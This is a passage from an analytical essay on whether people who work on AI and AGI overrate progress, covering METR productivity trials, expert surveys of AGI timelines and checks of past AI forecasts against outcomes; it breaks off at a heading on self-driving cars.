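Software developers have also misjudged how much AI helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a randomized trial for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools on each one.

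Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

The developers were again better at ranking than at estimating absolute amounts. Their predictions of how long individual tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, but they were wrong about whether AI would shorten the tasks.

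Vanity was not the main reason the developers overrated AI, because people with no personal stake in the tasks overrated it even more. A group of 54 machine learning experts predicted that AI would save the developers 38% of their time, and 34 economics experts predicted 39%, even though they could earn more money by being accurate.

The trial tested tools from early 2025, which are now well out of date. METR started a second one that August, but many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. According to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Ten developers from the first trial worked an estimated 18% faster with AI, and 47 new ones 4% faster, though both estimates were too imprecise to rule out a slowdown. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the trial was missing the people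 and tasks that AI was likely to help most, so the developers who stayed out because they were optimistic about AI may well have been right.

In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed the value of their work. On one question, the median worker said AI had doubled that value, compared with raising it by a factor of 1.3 a year earlier. METR had no independent measure to check this against, but it looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the resulting work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

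METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, and METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they corrected for it. METR also suggests that they may have corrected too much, or that they may have different tasks or less freedom to switch to tasks that suit AI.

Selection could be a fifth reason. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, compared with a much larger share of its staff and their contacts. If enthusiasts were more likely to answer the email, the staff would look cautious by comparison even if the staff had learned nothing from the trial. To test whether knowing about past errors helps, METR could tell a random half of respondents about the trial before asking for their estimates. When Yang and colleagues reminded business owners in Utah of their own forecast errors, the reminders made no difference.

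### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares people who work on long shots with people who work on ordinary problems. Rastogi and colleagues compared authors by gender and seniority, but not by subject or how risky their projects were. The ICML researchers compared papers by the same author, and METR compared people in different jobs. The studies show that researchers often overrate their own work, but not that those who overrate it most are drawn to long shots.

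Researchers who submit ordinary machine learning papers put their chances of acceptance at more than two and a half times the actual rate. This provides a baseline for people working on AGI or alignment. If they overrated their chances of success by the same factor, that would not be evidence that long-shot problems attract unusually overconfident people.

Conference papers can't settle how well scientists judge their own work, because long shots that fail completely are never submitted. A funder could do better by collecting forecasts from all its applicants, whether their projects are safe or risky.

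The funder would also have to decide whether to measure the error as a ratio or in percentage points. Someone who gives a project a 5% chance when its true chance is 2% overestimates by a factor of 2.5, as does an author who gives a paper a 65% chance when its true chance is 26%. But the first error is 3 percentage points and the second is 39. The ratio matters more for long shots, because it can make a project seem worth attempting when it isn't. It is also hard to measure, since telling reliably whether the true success rate was 2% or 5% would take roughly 300 such projects.

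## Surveys: do people working on AGI expect it sooner?

People who work on AGI have usually predicted earlier dates for it than other AI researchers have. AI Impacts, which also published Grace's 2015 post, makes the fullest case for treating this as a selection effect in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*.

### How sorting could produce early dates

The argument is that a person's forecast depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as optimism or a view of how fast technology has advanced. People who expect quick progress are more likely to go into AI. Within AI, those who expect human-level machines soon are more likely to go into AGI research. AGI researchers would therefore give earlier dates than randomly chosen people who knew the same facts. AI Impacts adds that this applies only when forecasts come from personal judgment, as most AI forecasts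 do, rather than from an explicit method that others can check.

The evidence is a set of public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. The predictions made since 2000 include 13 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from other people. Grace found that the AGI researchers' median date for human-level AI was 18 years earlier than the other AI researchers' median. About 85% of the AGI researchers, or roughly 11 of the 13, expected human-level AI sooner than the median AI researcher did. If the two groups had the same beliefs, that figure would be about 50%.

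These numbers are very small. A colleague of Grace's sorted the people into groups quickly, and probably already knew some of their dates. People in the collection had each used their own wording, so Grace had to interpret each statement as a rough claim about when human-level AI would become more likely than not.

AI Impacts concluded that AGI researchers' dates were probably too early, and that these researchers accounted for most of the error because they were the smaller group. For example, if AGI researchers make up 5% of the field and the field's average date is right, an 18-year gap means that AGI researchers are 17.1 years too early and everyone else is 0.9 years too late.

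But the field as a whole may be wrong. If its average date is 16 years too late, then with the same gap, the AGI researchers are only 1.1 years too early and everyone else is 16.9 years too late. The AGI researchers would be nearly right even though they had joined because of their temperament and knew no more than anyone else.

Sorting also distorts estimates of what the field believes if some groups make more predictions than others. In the example, the average date for the whole field is 0.9 years earlier than the date given by researchers outside AGI. But AGI researchers made 13 of the 29 statements by AI researchers in MIRI's collection. An average of those statements would be 8.1 years earlier than the date given by researchers outside AGI, and so about seven years too early for the field as a whole. According to AI Impacts, 80% of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI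 researchers, and around half of those at AGI researchers in particular.

Like Grace, AI Impacts accepts that expertise or wishful thinking could also explain the gap. It treats about two decades as a likely upper limit on the selection effect. That limit could be too low if knowing more about AI makes people expect AGI later, because expertise would then offset part of the effect.

### An earlier and harsher version

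Years before, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then working on how to make AGI safe, had made a related claim in *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008): "Today, AGI attracts people who fail to comprehend the difficulty of AGI." In his account, John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, took on general intelligence when nobody knew how hard it was, and eventually realized he couldn't do it. By 2008, someone as able as Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, knew how hard it was and worked on mainstream AI instead. He thought the people left in AGI were above-average scientists who didn't see the difficulty.

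This is a claim about ability and difficulty, whereas the AI Impacts argument holds even if those who enter the field are as able and well informed as those who don't. Yudkowsky relied mostly on his impressions of people he had met at conferences. He rated the typical attendee of an AGI conference above that of a mainstream one, but below the leading names in AI. He included himself in the criticism, since comparing himself with others who wanted to build AGI had left him far too impressed with himself.

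Yudkowsky thought a breakthrough might bring stronger researchers into the field. Several of the largest AI companies now aim to build AGI, so his description is a poor guide to who works on it today.

### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups the same question, which avoids the problem of differences in wording. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The table shows the median years.

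| Group | Answered | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The AGI attendees' median year for a 50% chance was eight to ten years earlier than the other groups', about half the gap in MIRI's collection. But their mean year was 2073, close to the most cited authors' 2072, because a few people in each group gave very late dates. The groups also hardly differed on when there would be a 10% chance.

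The AGI attendees and the top authors disagreed more about other questions. The median AGI attendee gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of HLMI, while the median top author gave 50%. None of the top authors thought that whole brain emulation (copying a brain's workings into software) was among the approaches that might contribute most to HLMI, but 46% of the AGI attendees did. The AGI conferences therefore seem to have attracted people who had distinctive views about methods and consequences and who also expected HLMI somewhat sooner.

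Differences in response rates then changed the overall result. The AGI attendees made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered. The median for all respondents was 2040, the same as the AGI attendees', although the median in every other group was 2048 or later. The first two groups probably replied at higher rates partly because they had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organized or hosted, and so knew who was asking.

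Two earlier polls that Müller and Bostrom describe suggest a larger divide. The first was taken in 2006 at a Dartmouth College conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, which many prominent AI researchers attended. Of the 123 people who answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 50 said it would take more than 50 years and another 50 said it would never happen. In the second poll, at an AGI conference three years later, the median year given for a 50% chance of machines doing Nobel-quality research was 2045. Only 21 people answered that poll and the questions were different, but the two audiences very likely held different views.

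### Who answers, and what they are asked

Researchers with strong views about AGI may be more willing to answer surveys about it, so survey results can reflect who chose to respond as well as who entered the field.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues responded. They were only 15% of those contacted, which is not unusual for a survey of this size. To limit selection bias, the researchers paid participants and revealed little about the subject before people agreed to take part. They also compared response rates across different kinds of researcher, found that most were similar, and saw no sign of a bias large enough to change the results much.

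Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The survey's overall forecast, an average of individual forecasts, was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Even if the 7.6% were all certain that HLMI would arrive by then, leaving them out would lower the average only to about 46%, so a few enthusiasts can't have produced the result.

A milder difference between respondents and everyone else is harder to rule out. If the 85% who didn't take part would have given HLMI an average 40% chance by 2047, the figure for everyone contacted would be 41.5%. An earlier survey, run by Grace's team in 2016, provides some evidence of such a difference. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents to that survey had spent less time in the field and had lower citation scores, and that researchers like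 that tended to expect HLMI sooner.

The wording of the question mattered more than any of this. Grace and colleagues defined HLMI as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave a random half of the respondents a set of years and asked how likely HLMI was by each. They gave the other half a set of probabilities and asked for the year when HLMI would reach each one. Respondents given years put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while those given probabilities put it 17 years away.

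Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. The two questions had different introductions, and some people may distinguish a job from the tasks it involves, but it isn't obvious what would be left of a job if machines could do every task.

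The 17-year difference between the two versions of the HLMI question can't come from selection, because respondents received one version at random. The difference is about as large as the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in MIRI's collection. The people in that collection had not all answered the same question, so some of the gap could have come from differences in what they meant by human-level AI.

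One pattern supports the first step of the AI Impacts argument, that forecasts depend on more than knowledge of AI. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America, although all had published at leading AI venues. The two groups may have specialized in different areas, but there is no obvious reason why either would know more about when HLMI will arrive.

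Opinions across the field can also change quickly. In the 2022 survey, the year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2060. It moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. This could mean that AGI researchers had expected AGI sooner because they saw the evidence first, and the rest of the field was catching up. It could also mean that everyone overreacted to one impressive product.

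### A panel without a clear divide

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has asked several kinds of expert the same questions every month since June 2025. The first three rounds included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 68 economists, 76 people in the AI industry and 119 policy researchers. The panel also includes members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. LEAP pays participants partly for accuracy, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

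Members of the AI industry didn't stand out from the economists, although they should have if people joined the industry because they expected rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's summary of the first three rounds, reports 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups on questions about AI progress. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, and since the same people answered many of the questions, 32 may not be meaningfully more.

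This doesn't rule out sorting among people who work on AGI. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the panel has no separate category for AGI researchers. Differences of a few years could easily go unnoticed in groups this small. Participation was also low. Of the 1,640 industry professionals on the organizers' full list, 57 (3.5%) took part, compared with 11% of the policy researchers. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to match the makeup of the group they had originally set out to survey, and this didn't change the main results. But weighting can't correct for differences in belief between participants and non-participants with similar recorded characteristics.

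Another survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), compared employees of the organizations that build the most advanced models with economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreements within them, and the median member of every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Most of the questions were about the economy, though, and someone can expect AGI soon while doubting that it will change growth much.

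People with the same job disagree widely. In the panel's first rounds, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems. Another quarter put the chance at 30% or less. In the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) likewise observe that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing. Different starting beliefs, as in Van den Steen's model, explain this more easily than some people having better information.

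The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. This could be because optimists go into AI or because experts know more. The superforecasters are a useful comparison because they didn't choose AI as a career and 60 of the 67 invited joined, so neither career choice nor the decision to take part is likely to have skewed their forecasts much. In the first three rounds they mostly agreed with the experts, although they expected slightly less progress where they differed. The experts' views therefore don't seem to depend much on who goes into AI.

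### Company leaders and the panel

The leaders of AI companies gave much earlier dates than any of these groups. *Introducing LEAP* lists some of their predictions. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying in August 2025 that it might take five to ten years.

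To compare the panel with these leaders, the institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI would outdo any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer by itself. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that the experts had actually been asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each of three scenarios as the best match for events. Their answers predicted vote shares rather than the probability of each scenario, just as predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote differs from giving her a 55% chance of winning.

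For example, someone might think rapid progress has a 10% chance. They might also expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Their best answer would be

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 10% = 17%

even though they think the chance of rapid progress is only 10%. The institute corrected its report and its summary, which now state that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard also objected that even the slowest of the three scenarios assumed a lot of progress, which could have influenced the answers. Connacher Murphy, an author of the report, replied that people only had to pick the closest match and that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes.

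The gap between the panel and the leaders also appears in forecasts about jobs. In May 2025, Amodei said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, whereas the median expert on the panel expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030.

### AGI dates in 2026

In its eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel answered direct questions about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

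The experts gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming that it arrives before 2100. Given an 80% chance that it does, the overall chance reaches 50% when the chance under that assumption reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%), which happens in roughly 2057. The question also asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which could be after AGI arrives if some panelists are slow to accept it.

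A few months later, some prominent people gave much earlier dates. Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave what he calls "Minimal AGI" a more than 50% chance of arriving before 2028, and provisionally estimated 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

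| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in about 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg | November 2026 | 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 35–65% chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 |

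Differences in definition can't explain the gap of about two decades here, because beating top experts at virtually all tasks is at least as demanding as the panel's definition. Timing may explain some of it. Between August 2025 and October 2026, Hassabis's estimate moved from 2030–2035 to about 2028 or 2029. The AI Futures Project's update reports that all its authors had recently moved their dates earlier too. The panel may also have changed its forecast since May.

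The gap between experts and superforecasters had already begun to close. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale that runs up to 10. Superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap by about half, while the public barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. By spring, superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts expected. If experts had been ahead because they saw the evidence first, outsiders who follow the evidence closely should catch up like this.

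Most of the remaining gap is between a few well-known people and everyone else, including the AI company employees who answered surveys. Selection at entry would make ordinary employees expect AGI sooner too, so it can't be the whole explanation. Selection could also affect who founds a company or becomes well known. People who doubt that AGI is possible are unlikely to start a company to build it, and journalists are more likely to report a forecast of two years than one of thirty. But leaders see unreleased models, which might justify earlier dates, and they need to attract investors and staff, which could tempt them to exaggerate. The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI, but its researchers chose to study a future they think may be close.

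These explanations all predict that the same people will give early dates, so asking more people for dates won't show which explanations are right. Legg's forecast will be easier to check than the panel's because it covers the next year or so, but one miss would be weak evidence of overconfidence.

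## Forecasts checked against what happened

The dates in many older AI forecasts have passed, so we can check who was wrong as well as who was optimistic. The field's founders were among the first to give dates, and most of theirs were decades too early.

### The founders' dates

In August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten people to study AI at Dartmouth College for two months. They hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve. They predicted a "significant advance" on at least one of these if a carefully selected group worked on it together for a summer.

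The Dartmouth proposal predicted progress on at least one of several problems in one summer, a much smaller claim than the promise to solve AI that later writers often take it to be. At the workshop in 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a program that proved theorems in logic, though they had started on it before they came. McCarthy and his colleagues wrote the proposal to ask for money, which gave them a reason to sound hopeful.

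Simon's later predictions are easier to check. In 1958, he and Newell wrote that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965, Simon wrote that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. Machines could not do this by 1985 and still can't. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation", which would mean the 1990s. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, although he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

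These men knew the state of the art better than anyone, but that helped little because nobody had yet run into the hardest parts of the problem. However, people quote Simon today because he was so wrong, and anyone who judges early AI researchers by their most famous predictions is choosing the largest errors. Colleagues who expected slow progress also had less reason to publish a date.

### Predictions that people volunteer

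In their 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed an earlier version of the MIRI collection instead of famous examples. It contained 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those still pending.

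That is a bad sign for the pending forecasts, because it suggests that people kept arriving at their dates in the same way. Twenty years is soon enough to be interesting and distant enough that few people will hold the forecaster to it. Some of these predictions could still come true, since someone who says "in twenty years" every year will eventually be right once, after many wrong predictions.

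Some of the pattern may come from how people compiled the collection. According to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, the earlier version often left out people who said AI would not arrive by some date. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor had bet on whether by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. The collection included Kurzweil's yes but left out Kapor's no. It also included several predictions of 70 years from a group whose members had apparently been asked to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The collection included only the first answer, so it would have shown a date 70 years away almost regardless of what the group believed.

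Even a careful collection of published forecasts would contain too many early dates, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it and publishers prefer alarming or surprising claims. AI Impacts gives the example of ten authors writing books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 mention it. The median date among all ten is about 2050, but the median date in the books is about 2025.

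The real effect seems to be smaller. AI Impacts compared volunteered statements with surveys, where most people decide to take part before seeing the questions. It estimated very roughly that the median date in the statements was less than a decade earlier than in the surveys. Any effect of optimists being more likely to join the field would be additional, because it affects surveys too.

Public predictions about the near future have also tended to be too early. *2025 in AI predictions* checks predictions about 2025 made from 2023 to 2025 and finds that most overestimated AI. It adds that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive results.

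*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also overestimated the pace of progress in its first year. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months, and something the scenario puts at the end of 2027 would happen in 2029, a much smaller error than Simon's.

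Listening to optimists can make a forecast worse. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) found that he did worse where he had relied on a few bullish experts or on how fashionable an area seemed, and better in areas he knew or where he could extend a numerical trend. He gave himself a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50% every time. This is one person's record for one year.

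### A tournament that underestimated AI

When researchers have asked everyone the same questions, recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 specialists and superforecasters in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known outcomes.

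The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on four questions about AI. Three were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for comparing AI systems. The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
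| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI's progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more than the specialists, who had chosen to work on AI and were more optimistic about its progress. If the four results were independent, the specialists' probabilities would make this set of outcomes about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' would. But better language models were behind all four results, so the four questions amount to little more than one test.

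Specialists were more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, and their forecasts were further off. The median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the machines captured 10,000.

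Specialists tended to predict more progress in both fields, and whether that made their forecasts less accurate depended on how fast the field moved. Suppose outsiders expect some measure to improve by 10 points, and insiders always expect 50% more, so they predict 15. The insiders seem well informed if the measure improves by 20 points and too optimistic if it improves by 5, even though their reasoning is the same in both cases. A good record in one fast-moving field therefore can't show whether they had better information. That would take forecasts from many fields, including some where progress stalled.

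Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual specialists and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. But combining forecasts, like combining reviewers' scores, can't remove a mistake that most people share, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve.

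More questions from the tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Enthusiasts who were not too optimistic

The 2025 AI Digest survey tested the forecasts of a group that expected HLMI much earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed the forecasts of the survey's 421 participants, most of whom had found it through posts on X and AI Digest's newsletter. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of that group had five years or less.

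Participants predicted the best scores that AI would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
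| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The FrontierMath result is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. The organizers updated the survey's reference scores several weeks after its release, so people who answered later had less progress left to predict.

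The forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the correct figure at about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

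The forecasters did no better than a coin flip on whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26.

Epoch AI also compared people who expected HLMI before 2030 with those who expected it later. Those who expected it sooner tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group that expected it later did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

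These participants were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else, but they did not overestimate its progress much over one year, and they badly underestimated revenue. But people who fill in a long forecasting survey may be unusually careful. The survey is also a weak test of their dates for HLMI, because two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

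### Dated milestones from surveys

AI researchers have also given dates for specific tasks, and some of those dates have passed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey in which machine learning researchers estimated when 32 tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to, so a task that a lab completes today may have been feasible a year ago.

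Levermore (2023) checked the 32 tasks in February 2023. The researchers had expected about 9 of them to happen by then, and in his judgment 10 had. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). The score would have been about 0.27 if the researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. The forecasts therefore did not clearly lean towards optimism or pessimism.

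They were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that happened, would have scored 0.21, the same as the researchers. The researchers knew something about the order, since Levermore got a much worse score of 0.31 when he randomly shuffled their forecasts among the tasks. AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and coding but slower in games and robotics.

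The next table gives the dates by which researchers thought each task would have a 50% chance of being feasible. The 2023 dates come from the larger survey by Grace and colleagues.

| Task | Survey | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2016 | 2019 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | Done by February 2023 |
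| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2016 | 2024 | Done by February 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | Done by late 2025 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Done in 2026 |

The Angry Birds miss may reflect the choice of question more than the abilities of AI, because labs had little reason to put much effort into the game. Nobody can be sure what a lab could have done if it had tried.

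Researchers made their largest errors about mathematics. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in North America. The best human score was 90. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected this to happen 25 years later than it did.

In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous mathematical problem within 27 years. The question gave the Millennium Prize Problems as an example and required AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans". Less than three years later, OpenAI had released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, and soon after, Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's part in the second proof might rule it out on a strict reading of the question, but either way the forecast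 was more than 20 years too late.

Researchers also expected that AI would not routinely find and prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals until 2045. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of their own predictions, reports that within a couple of months AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions, with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Several AI systems also got perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad. The forecaster judged mathematics to be well ahead of expectations, but logistics and video to be about on track.

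Many researchers seem not to have kept up with what AI could already do. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum copy of Levermore's post, called the milestone forecasts in the 2022 survey "total garbage" because respondents gave future dates for tasks that AI had already done. Grace and colleagues had kept all the old tasks in the survey, whether or not AI could already do them. Of the 18 tasks they compared across surveys, 15 had later forecast dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016.

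This weakens the expertise explanation, at least for AI researchers in general. A researcher can publish a paper on image recognition without knowing how well AI writes essays or proves theorems. People who work on AGI have more reason to follow progress across many tasks, so they might be better informed about it even if optimism drew them to the subject.

### Forecasts for the next few months

Forecasts by LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, have been too low even over short periods. In late 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

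The jump was smaller than it sounds. According to a note on the results, the set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Earlier models had together solved three, although none had solved more than one. Even so, the panel's five-year forecast was out of date within weeks.

In spring 2026, the panel forecast a METR measure called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds how long the tasks can be before AI's success rate falls below a given level, in this case 80%. When the survey opened on April 20, the best AI system had a time horizon of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

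On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts' forecast, with more than seven months still to go. The survey stayed open until May 11, so a few people may have known the result when they answered. The superforecasters were slightly more optimistic than the experts on this question and on eight-hour tasks, but not in the 2022 tournament.

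### Self-driving cars

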